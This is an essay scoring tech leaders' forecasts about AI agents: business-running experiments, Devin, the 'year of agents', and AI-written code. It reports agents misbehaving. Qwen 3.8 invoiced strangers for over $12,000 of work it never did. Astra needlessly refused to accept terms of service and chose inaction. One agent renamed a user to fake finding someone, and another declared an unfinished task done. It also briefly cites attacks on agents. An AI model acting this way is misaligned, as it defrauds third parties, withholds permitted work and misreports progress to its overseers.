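The company then gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that after 72 hours they had earned nothing and sent 2,797 spam emails. Qwen 3.8 had sent strangers invoices for over $12,000 for work it never did. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices at once, but if enough strangers had paid, the agent's bank balance would have looked like a success, which is why the word "legally" in Suleyman's 2026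 version matters.

The experiment closest in design is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each devised and started five online businesses, with $1,000 for each. The rules banned unsolicited messages and the sale of anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot, and they required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

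All fifteen businesses lost money. Together they took $826 from twelve sales and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. Fable made eleven of the sales, mostly same-day funeral programs and energy reports for builders, and lost an average of $203 per business. Astra sold nothing but had the smallest average loss, $89, because it spent little. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, a conclusion based more on pessimism than on data. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses, a step Suleyman's rules would have let a person take.

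Fable may have been closer to breaking even than the result suggests. It took in $698 and lost about $1,013, so it spent about $1,711. All its sales came through Google ads, and 1.7% of clicks led to a purchase, which implies about 650 clicks. A typical business run by people converts about 4% of clicks. At that rate, Fable would have made 26 sales worth about $1,640, almost enough to cover its spending if the extra orders cost nothing to deliver. But breaking even on a few thousand dollars would still be far from gaining $900,000 in three months, which requires a profit of $10,000 a day.

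Suleyman had expected the difficulties to lie in planning and memory. Models have improved at both, as the vending results show, and the agents of 2026 could build a website and take payments without much trouble. They mainly lacked customers. Three days is a short time for any new shop to find some, so the online experiments are weak evidence of what the same agents would do in three months.

| Experiment | Starting money | Duration | Result | Human part |
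|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman's test | $100,000 | "A few months" | $1 million | Approvals, bank account, signatures |
| Project Vend, first phase | Small | About a month | Loss | Restocking, acting as wholesaler |
| Project Vend, second phase | Small | Several months | Few loss-making weeks by the end | Confirming purchases, deliveries, rescues |
| Vending-Bench 2, best model | $500 (simulated) | One simulated year | $15,515 | None |
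| Andon Market | $100,000 | Five months | About $60,000 left | Lease, large purchases, shop staff |
| Bottleneck Labs, seven models | $300 each | 72 hours | No revenue | Setting up, cancelling invoices |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | $1,000 per business | 77 hours | Average loss of $183 | None allowed, though Astra asked 21 times |

### Scoring the test and the forecast

No agent had publicly passed the test by 14 July 2025, two years after the article, and none has by 6 December 2026. A merchant whose agent made the money might keep it private, but an AI company would have good reason to advertise it. Almost 41 months have passed since the article, compared with the 24 Suleyman mentioned, so the delay ratio is at least 1.7.

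| Claim | Time allowed | Deadline verdict | Has it happened by 6 December 2026? | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023: an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million | 24 months | False, but hedged | No | Above 1.7 |
| January 2024: AI will be able to create and run a business (at a loss or not) | 60 months | Not due until January 2029 | Yes | 0.6 or less |
| The same, if the business must make a profit | 60 months | Not due until January 2029 | No | Above 0.57 |

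The first row doesn't count for or against Suleyman, because he wrote "could". The 2024 claim is firmer. The fifteen online businesses already satisfy it on the generous reading, since agents thought them up and ran them. The profitable vending machines don't satisfy the stricter reading, because people set up the business and kept confirming its purchases. An agent has until January 2029 to meet that reading.

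## Devin, announced as the first AI software engineer (2024)

On 12 March 2024, Cognition, a San Francisco start-up, announced an AI agent that it had already built. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, by Cognition's chief executive, Wu (2024), called Devin "a tireless, skilled teammate" that could carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". Wu's examples included fixing bugs, publishing a website and training an AI model from only a link to a research project. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs*, the company also announced that Devin had passed practical job interviews at leading AI companies and completed real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace.

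Wu wrote that Devin would free engineers for more interesting problems, not that it would replace them, though under the heading "Hire Devin" he also invited companies to put it to work. LeadDev's *What is Devin and can it really replace developers?* (2024) reported that the launch had "spooked developers around the world". *Introducing Devin*, a collection by Zvi Mowshowitz, includes the reaction of Aravind Srinivas, head of the search company Perplexity, who thought it the first agent demonstration that "seems to cross the threshold of what is human level and works reliably". A reader quoted in Slashdot's *Cognition Emerges From Stealth To Launch AI Software Engineer 'Devin'* (2024) predicted that Devin would start with the easiest tickets (the small work orders that programmers pick up from a shared list) and "in a year or two" be "able to handle 99% of them".

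### How Devin worked

Devin ran the same kind of loop as AutoGPT, but on its own isolated computer with a command line, a code editor and a web browser. The user typed a request into a chat, and Devin wrote a plan, worked through it, and changed it when something failed or the user commented. In a 2024 talk summarized by AI Engineer, Wu asked Devin for a game that would help him learn the names of a conference's speakers, and supplied a table of names and photographs. Devin planned the work, set up a web application, read the table, built the game and put a first version online after some minutes.

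### The SWE-bench result

The strongest evidence at the launch was Devin's score on SWE-bench. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin attempted 570 problems, a random quarter of the full test, and solved 79, or 13.86%. The best earlier result was 1.96%, from Anthropic's Claude 2 with a separate program that picked out the relevant files. Claude 2 reached 4.80% when researchers told it exactly which files to edit.

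The sample was large enough to rule out luck, with a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. Cognition also published Devin's code changes, deleted the later history of each project so that Devin couldn't look up the solution, and inspected the successful runs for copying. But Claude 2 only wrote a change, while Devin had up to 45 minutes to run the code, read the errors and try again, so the sevenfold gap reflects what a model gains from tools and repeated attempts as much as anything special about Devin.

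In one success, a bug report in a machine-learning library suggested a faulty line of code, and Devin copied it. When the tests failed, Devin read the errors and corrected the line. In a typical failure, Devin was asked to add an option to every dataset in the same library. It changed several but missed two, so it failed. When Cognition supplied the final tests in advance, the success rate rose to 23% on a sample of 100. Part of that rise came from tests that gave away answers, since at least one required the exact wording of an error message.

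Some readers misunderstood what the score measured. One line in *Introducing Devin* describes Devin as doing real Upwork jobs "13.8% of the time?!", but the score comes from SWE-bench, which contains no freelance jobs.

### The freelance job

The evidence that Devin could do Upwork jobs was a video of a single job, which the programmer Carl Brown rebutted in April 2024 on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs. According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, the client wanted to run an existing set of road-damage models on a rented Amazon server and had asked for detailed instructions for doing so. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the posting, which omitted the request for instructions, and told it to figure the job out. Devin wrote code and a report instead of the instructions.

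The video also showed Devin finding and fixing an error in a file that wasn't part of the client's project, but that Devin had written itself. The work took many hours, while Brown did what the client had asked for in about 30 minutes. The client, who also posted a video, agreed that Devin had missed the point of the job. Much of the blame belongs to the people who shortened the request, but Wu had written that Devin "could do" real Upwork jobs, and it didn't do the one job shown.

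### A month at Answer.AI

Devin went on general sale in December 2024, at $500 a month. *Testing Devin* (2024) describes how an engineer at Liquid AI tried it on ten tasks for the company's chat application. Devin completed the simplest task and partly completed another, for $212.

The best-known test came from Answer.AI, a small research lab. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) lists 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results across 20 tasks.

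| Kind of task | Tasks | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Do research | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analyze existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modify an existing project | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The first task went well. Devin read the documentation of two services, guided the user through the menus to set up access, and moved the data from one to the other. The failures took several forms:

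- **Attempting the impossible.** Asked to combine several applications in a way that the hosting service didn't support, Devin spent over a day trying and invented features that the service lacked.
- **Getting stuck.** It was supposed to collect an author's 25 latest papers from Google Scholar, but never got past reading the page's code.
- **Overcomplicated code.** One tester found the result more confusing than writing the program from scratch.
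- **Apparent success.** A color theme looked right until the tester tried to change it. The theme did nothing, and the colors were the defaults.
- **Looking in one place.** When a login failed, Devin studied the script that the user suspected and never suggested that the fault might be elsewhere. It was.

Tangermann, in *Blame Devin*, called Devin "astonishingly bad at its job" based on this test. Devin succeeded at 3 of the 20 tasks, a result compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 5 to 36%. Several tasks also used Answer.AI's own little-known software, which put Devin at a disadvantage, but most companies have their own software that no model has seen much of.

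The testers' bigger complaint was that they couldn't tell in advance which tasks would succeed. A low success rate is tolerable if failed attempts take little time. Suppose an engineer needs 90 minutes for a task, and a failed attempt by Devin leaves nothing useful. Delegating then saves time on average only if instructing Devin and checking the result takes less than 90 minutes multiplied by its success rate, which is 13.5 minutes at 15%. One Answer.AI tester spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature, then wrote it in about 90 minutes.

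### The record after January 2025

The Liquid AI engineer kept the subscription. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), he compared using Devin to having three to five interns per engineer, with five about the limit because someone had to finish the interns' work. But he found that Devin failed when tasks became slightly more complex, and he told colleagues not to worry about their jobs.

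About eighteen months after the launch, Cognition assessed Devin in *Devin's 2025 Performance Review*. Customers were merging, or accepting, 67% of Devin's pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), up from 34% a year earlier. By the calculation above, an engineer can spend an hour on instructions and checking at a 67% merge rate and still break even. Cognition described Devin as "senior-level at codebase understanding but junior at execution". Devin was best at clearly specified work that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. It couldn't handle an ambiguous project alone, and usually did worse when the user changed the requirements halfway through.

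Outsiders can check Devin's results on public projects, though not figures from customers' private code. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) collected 24,893 of Devin's public pull requests. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,252 of them, from December 2024 to July 2025, and found that projects had merged 61.6%. The weekly merge rate rose from about 60% to 80%, even though new features, which projects reject more often than documentation, made up a growing share of Devin's work. None of the four competing agents showed a similar rise. Projects merged 45.6% of Devin's bug fixes, compared with 83% of those by OpenAI's Codex.

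Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, give a much lower figure. Popular Python projects merged only 512 of 1,355 Devin pull requests (38%) up to November 2025, the lowest share among five agents. Pinna and colleagues had left out pull requests that nobody else reviewed or commented on, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, maintainers of public projects were less satisfied with Devin than Cognition's customers were.

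Code that passes review can still be bad. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that 14.5% of Devin's merged changes were followed by a reversal within 90 days, against 11.5% of people's changes and 6.1% of Codex's. The paper counts any reversal in the most-edited file, even one that undoes a different change, so all these rates may be too high. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later repairs and checked that each one fixed the original change. It found that 3.7% of Devin's merged changes needed such a repair within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of human changes over a slightly different period. Devin itself submitted 73% of the repairs to its own work. People choose which tasks to give an agent, so these numbers don't cleanly compare skill, but by these measures Devin's accepted work is only somewhat less dependable than a person's.

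Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026), from May, put the company's revenue at an annual rate of $492 million and reported that Devin committed 89% of the code at Cognition, with other agents committing the rest. By September the annual rate was almost $900 million, according to Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026), and it passed $1 billion the same month. Some of that revenue comes from other products, including the code editor Windsurf. Shao (2026), in *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*, reports that 14,000 engineers at Citigroup use Devin. The bank's chief executive credited Devin with making in-house development efficient enough to cut spending on outside technology suppliers by 30%.

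User reports remain mixed. Devin averages 4.3 out of 5 in 82 reviews on the software site G2, but West (2026), in *I Gave Devin 10 Real Tasks. It Completed 3*, got results little better than Answer.AI's, though at $20 a month. A McKinsey survey of 334 software leaders, which covered AI tools in general and not only Devin, suggests that results depend heavily on the employer. Among the organizations surveyed, AI more than doubled productivity in the top quarter and reduced it in 30%, according to Dina (2026), in *Cognition and McKinsey team up to sell Devin to large companies*.

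### Better models or a better product

Devin is a scaffold that runs largely on other companies' models, so it improves whenever they do. In 2024, Cognition tried OpenAI's o1-preview in Devin in place of GPT-4o. It reported in *A review of OpenAI's o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* that Devin became more likely to find the cause of a problem instead of treating the symptoms. Answer.AI later complained that Devin treated symptoms, among other weaknesses. Similarly, a McKinsey partner quoted by Dina said many coding tools were useful only for narrow tasks until late 2025, when more capable models made longer work possible.

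Wu disagrees. He told Shao that better models make the surrounding product more important, because engineers need more ways to direct and inspect the work. He has an obvious interest in this being true, and the history of Codex counts against him. OpenAI released Codex in May 2025, more than a year after Devin's launch. By July, Codex had opened about 17 times as many public pull requests as Devin, and projects had merged a larger share of them. OpenAI already had far more customers, which explains the volume but not the higher share.

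The product's contribution is easier to see in scale and cost. One bank had hundreds of thousands of files to convert to a new system. Copies of Devin worked on them in parallel, taking three to four hours per file, compared with 30 to 40 for an engineer. Cognition also sends routine work to cheaper models. The models probably account for most of the improvement in Devin's abilities, and the product for much of the growth in its use by companies. Nobody has published a test that holds either the models or the product constant over the whole period, so how much each contributed is unknown.

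### Scoring three readings of the announcement

"AI software engineer" can mean at least three things. Cognition's announcement was in the present tense, so the deadline for each meaning is 12 March 2024, the day of the announcement.

Devin solved 79 problems, so it could already finish some engineering tasks alone that day. This is true even if maintainers would have rejected half of its solutions, the share they rejected in METR's later research.

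The announcement called Devin a "skilled teammate" about 18 months too early. Devin was not a useful junior colleague for Answer.AI in January 2025. By that autumn, Cognition's customers were merging two thirds of Devin's work, and the public data, though less favorable, also show changes good enough to keep. A stricter judge would expect a junior colleague to adapt when the task changes, which Devin still did badly that autumn, by Cognition's own account.

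Devin does not replace an engineer. Cognition's newest product, Devin Bots, manages teams of Devin agents for days or weeks, but people still set the goals and decide what it may change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), by Cognition's own researchers, found that the most capable models struggled to write code that maintainers would accept. Cognition now promises on its website to expand human capacity "not by replacing meaningful work". Commentators are more to blame than Wu for the idea that Devin replaces engineers, though he invited it by calling Devin a software engineer.

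| Claim, March 2024 | Time allowed | Deadline verdict | Has it happened by 6 December 2026? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin can finish some engineering tasks alone | None (present tense) | True | Yes | None |
| Devin works as a junior colleague | None (present tense) | False | Yes, on clearly specified work | About 18 months |
| Devin replaces an engineer | None (present tense) | False | No | Over 32 months |
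| Slashdot reader: it will handle 99% of tickets | 24 months | False | No | Ratio above 1.3 |

The Slashdot reader's prediction is closer to right if it allows for engineers directing the work. But Devin's share of the code at Cognition in May 2026 was 89%, still short of 99%, and few employers resemble a company that builds coding agents. The reader also wrote that engineers "may become like bot farmers", each herding ten to a thousand bots. This is close to how Cognition now describes an engineer's job, but it earns no credit because of the word "may".

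## "2025 is the year of AI agents"

In January 2025, while Answer.AI's staff were writing up their poor results from a month with Devin, the heads of much larger companies were promising agents for every kind of office work and for errands at home. The slogan began as the headline of an Axios article, *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025), which reports what Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January. Weil predicted that 2025 would be the year when ChatGPT went from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you". His examples were filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations, and he said, "We're going to be able to do that, no question."

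### The claims and four ways to test them

Weil introduced his forecast with "I think". By March he had dropped the hedge and told a conference in Las Vegas that "this is the year", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Product Chief Says ChatGPT Will Become Agentic in 2025* (2025).

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more careful. In *Reflections* (2025), he wrote that the first agents "may" "join the workforce" that year and noticeably change what companies produce. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025), which dates the post to 6 January, changes "may" to "will" in its opening.

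Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most ambitious claim. He told the Financial Times he thought that in 2025 AI would be able to do what "a PhD student or an early degree professional" can do (quoted in Marcus, 2025, *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*).

Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, called agents "digital labor". He said that today's chief executives are probably the last to manage only humans, according to Axios' *Salesforce chief predicts today's CEOs will be the last with all-human workforces* (2025). The next day he told a panel that chief executives would manage digital workers too "from this point forward", according to Cooban's *Today's CEOs are the last to manage all-human workforces, says Marc Benioff*. All four men had agents to sell, and Salesforce had just put one into the official app for Davos attendees.

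"The year of agents" can mean that companies released agents, that the agents were reliable, that many people used them, or that they changed what companies produce. 2025 went well for agents by some of these tests and badly by others, so a single verdict on the slogan would hide the differences.

### Operator and ChatGPT agent

Companies did release agents in 2025. Two days after Weil's remarks, OpenAI launched Operator, which uses a web browser on the customer's behalf, as a "research preview". Axios (2025) described the demonstrations as slightly easier ways to buy concert tickets and order groceries. In July OpenAI followed it with ChatGPT agent, which had its own virtual computer and could look at a calendar, browse the web, download a file, edit it and check the result. Anthropic released a similar agent for the Chrome browser. Even Marcus, who had predicted on 1 January that agents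 would be "endlessly hyped" and far from reliable outside very narrow uses, agreed by the summer that all the big companies had introduced them.

The agents often failed at simple things. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, describes how ChatGPT agent spent fourteen minutes on a property website and couldn't select an option from a drop-down menu. One of Marcus's readers asked it for a report like the ones they wrote at work, and got outdated facts, muddled names of government programs and footnotes that turned into gibberish. Security was another weakness. Marcus cites a large test of attacks meant to make agents misbehave, in which 1.45% succeeded even against the most secure agent. That rate is worrying for a program with access to someone's email and credit card.

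These stories come from critics, who had reason to pick the worst ones. The usage figures are stronger evidence. According to The Information, ChatGPT agent peaked at 4 million weekly users among paying customers, around its launch. That was about 11% of paying customers but only 0.6% of the 680 million people who used ChatGPT every week, a share OpenAI had hoped would reach 10%. A few months later, fewer than a million paying customers were using the agent. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

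A person with knowledge of the project told The Information that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent. The investment firm Radical Ventures (2025), which had predicted that web agents would go mainstream in 2025, marked its prediction wrong at the end of the year and gave a simpler explanation, that agents "demo well" but don't work reliably enough for everyday use. The fall in users supports Radical's explanation, since at least three quarters of the people who tried ChatGPT agent at its peak had stopped using it, though some of them were no doubt only curious to begin with.

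### Two tests of office work

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built an imaginary software company to find out how much ordinary office work agents could do. As Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, describe it, the company has internal websites for code, documents, project plans and chat, and a language model plays the colleagues. The 175 tasks come from software development, project management, personnel, finance and administration. Each task has several checkpoints worth a number of points, and the agent completes the task only if it passes them all. A second measure gives partial credit:

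score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the updated results, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. Those two numbers imply that it earned about 48% of all the points but only about a quarter of the points on the tasks it failed, so most of its failures were not near misses.

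A new employee would be unlikely to make some of these mistakes. One agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, received a name, and considered the task finished without contacting her. Another couldn't get past a welcome message because it didn't click the "x". A third couldn't find the person it was supposed to ask for information, so it renamed another user to match that person's name.

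Agents did better at software engineering than at administration or finance, although most people would find the engineering harder. Xu and colleagues suspect that this is partly because models learn from huge amounts of public code, while companies keep their spreadsheets and expense claims private.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a much harder test. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include animated videos, architectural plans, product designs, games and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the same instructions and files, and it succeeds if at least two of the three human judges think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. Individual judgments agreed 94% of the time.

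In results published in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded at six of the 240 projects (2.5%). ChatGPT agent succeeded at three, earning $520 of a possible $143,991 at the professionals' prices. The judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. One typical failure was an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

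An agent that did half of each freelance project would score zero on this test, so the 2.5% score doesn't measure how much remote work agents were useful for. The index also leaves out some of the work that agents did best, such as programming the parts of a website that visitors don't see, because the judges couldn't easily inspect it. TheAgentCompany is biased in the agents' favor, because its tasks are short and its instructions are clear. Even so, a 30% completion rate on those tasks would be too low for a human employee to keep the job.

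Both results count against Amodei's claim if it means that AI could do the work of a junior professional in general. A narrower reading has more support. Radical Ventures lists three start-ups whose AI systems wrote research papers entirely on their own in the first half of 2025 and had them accepted after blind review, two at conference workshops and one in the main proceedings of a leading conference. Getting papers accepted is a large part of a PhD student's job, but the start-ups could choose to submit only their best attempts.

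### Coding agents and the argument over 2025

Agents worked better for programmers in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code in February and OpenAI released Codex in May, and both became serious businesses. Coding agents could learn from test results and error messages, which an agent doesn't get when it is stuck on a drop-down menu.

Newport makes the strongest case against the slogan in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*. He lists the forecasts by Altman, Weil and Benioff and concludes that "none of that ended up happening". In his view, the industry expected coding agents' skill to carry over to other kinds of work, and it didn't. He also quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who complained of "overpredictions" and preferred to speak of the decade of the agent.

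Newport is right about the other kinds of work, but he places the rise of Claude Code and Codex "in previous years". Both came out in 2025, so he treats the best evidence for Altman and Weil's forecasts as if it predated them. A commenter on his essay more accurately called 2025 "the year of coding agents".

In *AI agents arrived in 2025*, Carnegie Mellon researcher von Davier (2026) argues the opposite, that 2025 was the year when agents moved out of research laboratories and became everyday tools for developers and consumers. This is hard to dispute for developers. For consumers, it is true only in the sense that they could buy an agent, since so few kept using one.

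Companies outside the software industry were mostly still experimenting. *2025 was the year of agentic AI. How did we do?* (Kell, 2025) cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which 30% of organizations were exploring agents and only 11% used them regularly. Some companies using agents reported benefits. The bank Capital One built an agent for car dealers that answers buyers' questions and books test drives, and reported that it was 55% more successful at turning inquiries into sales. PepsiCo used agents to test software and found gaps that its staff would have missed. Salesforce had closed 18,000 deals for its agent platform in just over a year, though investors had hoped for faster growth.

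These are the companies' own accounts, but little more evidence is needed to judge Altman's forecast. He wrote of "the first" agents and did not say how many companies' output would change. His forecast came true on time if a few companies are enough, but 11% is far too few if he meant companies in general.

### Muse, Dots and the offices of 2026

The slogan came up again at Davos a year later. OODAloop's *CEOs at Davos Are Buying Into the Agentic AI Hype* quotes a forecast that 2026 "will actually be the year of agentic AI".

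This was closer to the truth for personal agents. Mark Zuckerberg said on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September for customers on its more expensive plans. On 2 December it opened them to anyone paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots are very close to what Weil had described. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a customer connects, without waiting for a request each time.

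Accounts and users are different measures, since someone who sets up an account may never come back, but Muse's ten million accounts in two countries are a much better start than ChatGPT agent's 4 million users worldwide. If Muse loses users as fast as ChatGPT agent did, it will have about 2.5 million left by the spring. Muse is also far from OpenAI's old goal of 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users, which would have been 68 million people. The number of accounts also doesn't measure how often Muse gets the right table at the right restaurant.

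Agents also spread to office workers who don't program. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), published in June, tracks the use of Codex, which by then had become a tool for general office work. The number of non-programmers using it through their employers was 189 times higher than in August 2025. OpenAI doesn't give the starting number, but a multiple that large usually means it was tiny. In May, 70% of a sample of individual users asked Codex at least once for something that would take a person over an hour, and 26% asked for something that would take over eight. A language model estimated those times, and the figures count requests whether or not Codex fulfilled them.

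Until August 2025, Codex accounted for less than 10% of the average OpenAI employee's use of the company's AI, measured by the amount of text. By December 2025, it accounted for most of the average engineer's use, and around April 2026 the same became true in the legal, finance and recruiting departments. These shares exaggerate how much work had moved to agents, because an agent produces far more text per request than a chatbot does. If this counts as joining the workforce, the prediction came true in 2025 for OpenAI's engineers, but about four months late for the other three departments.

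Reliability improved too, from a very low level. In July 2026, *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reported new Remote Labor Index results for three models. The best, Claude Fable 5, scored 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| Agent or model | Results published | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | October 2025 | 1.3% |
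| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |

Some of this progress came from the test setup rather than the models. The testers gave the agents up to 24 hours per project, over 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized the work until it passed review. Stronger models have come out since July, so the best rate today is probably higher.

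Even Fable 5 failed at five out of six projects. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different stone, and the judges found Fable's design much better than earlier attempts but still unprofessional. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered was crude and untextured. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, that judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges. A company that lets one agent check another's work may therefore overestimate how reliable its agents are.

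Failed attempts also add to the cost of using Fable 5, which could spend up to $150 on each project. If it had spent the full amount every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with the $633 that professionals charged on average. Most attempts stayed under the limit, so the actual cost was lower, but it leaves out the work of finding the one good result among six.

METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI, but on the Remote Labor Index, agents were no less successful at long projects than at short ones. They could produce digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A horizon of one work week in software and research therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do a week of every kind of office work.

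### Scoring the year of agents

Companies released agents on schedule. Wide use of personal agents came almost a year late, if 10 million accounts count as wide use. Agents are still not reliable across ordinary professional work, and there is no good evidence that they have changed the output of most companies.

| Claim, January 2025 | Time allowed | Deadline verdict | Has it happened by 6 December 2026? | Delay ratio |
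|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weil: ChatGPT will do things in the real world | 11 months | True | Yes | About 0.5 |
| The slogan, read as wide use of personal agents | 11 months | False | Yes, on a generous reading | About 1.9 |
| Altman: agents change the output of some companies | 12 months | True, but hedged | Yes | 1 or less |
| Altman: agents change the output of most companies | 12 months | False, but hedged | Not shown | Above 1.9 if not |
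| Amodei: AI does some of a PhD student's work | 12 months | True | Yes | About 0.5 or less |
| Amodei: AI does a junior professional's work in most fields | 12 months | False | No | Above 1.9 |
| Benioff: today's chief executives are the last with all-human staff | Until they retire | Not due | Only at some companies | None |

Weil's score is based on the July 2025 launch of ChatGPT agent, which did things in the real world, though many of them badly. His score would be lower if "no question" meant that customers could rely on the agent to fill out a form. Altman's prediction doesn't count for or against him because he wrote "may".

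The score for Amodei's forecast depends on how it is read, more than the others do. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models were "beginning to do PhD and professional stuff" and had gone beyond that in code, which fairly describes the narrow reading. On the broad reading, the Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's tests of research work both count against him, even with 2026 models. Mustafa Suleyman made a similar forecast with a later date. According to Newport's *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?*, he predicted in February 2026 that "human-level performance on most if not all professional tasks" would come within twelve to eighteen months, which means by August 2027 at the latest.

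## "AI will write 90% of code" within six months (2025)

Agents did better at programming than at any other kind of work in 2025, and Dario Amodei's best-known forecast was about programming. At the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, the council's president asked him whether AI would make people more productive or leave them idle. Amodei used code as an example. He described a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code". The full exchange is in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025).

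He said programmers would still have to specify what an app should do, settle the overall design, make new code work with other people's, and judge whether the design was secure. As long as tasks like these remained, he expected programmers to get more done. He didn't say that 90% of them would be out of work by September. He expected AI systems to take over "all those little islands" eventually, but gave no date.

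The press coverage was less careful. In *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fortune, 2025), Fore wrote that the prediction "could kill thousands of jobs", and the caption under Amodei's photograph changed his "may" to "will". Fore also quoted a rival forecast from IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who thought AI could write "more like 20-30%" of code.

### Whose code, and how to count it

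Amodei may have meant the code written at Anthropic or all code written anywhere. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which sounds like a report about his own company. But he was answering a question about employment in general, and he spoke of a "world". When he defended the forecast that October, he cited both Anthropic and other companies it worked with, which would have been unnecessary if he had meant only Anthropic. The broad reading is more natural, and limiting the forecast to Anthropic is generous to him.

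What counts as writing code also matters. The usual measure is the model-written share of the lines a company merges into the code its staff share or its customers use. A wider measure includes any useful model output, such as a script that somebody runs once and deletes. People who worry about jobs are asking instead about the share of the work. Someone who spends a morning deciding how a payment system should handle refunds, then has a model write the 400 lines, has done much of the work without writing any code.

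### The six-month mark

After the deadline passed in September, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* judged the forecast to be nowhere near reality. It relied on somewhat old figures, citing more than 25% for Google from November 2024 and 20 to 30% for Microsoft from April 2025, which covered only some of Microsoft's projects. Newer figures were also below 90%. Google put its share at 50% that fall. Meta was evidently below 90% too, since its internal goal for the last quarter of 2025 was for agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*.

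Amodei defended the prediction by pointing to Anthropic. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code, and complained that people thought he had been wrong because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff of Salesforce that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked if he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said that it was true on many teams but "not uniformly".

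Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, examined this defense in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, using Amodei's public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees. He concluded that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but more like 50% across the company. Counting one-off scripts, the share was probably closer to 90%, though he doubted that most listeners would understand the claim that way. He also criticized Amodei for saying "absolutely true" and then qualifying it with so little emphasis that journalists reported only the first part. Greenblatt's 50% is an outsider's estimate, but Anthropic offered no measurement of its own at the time.

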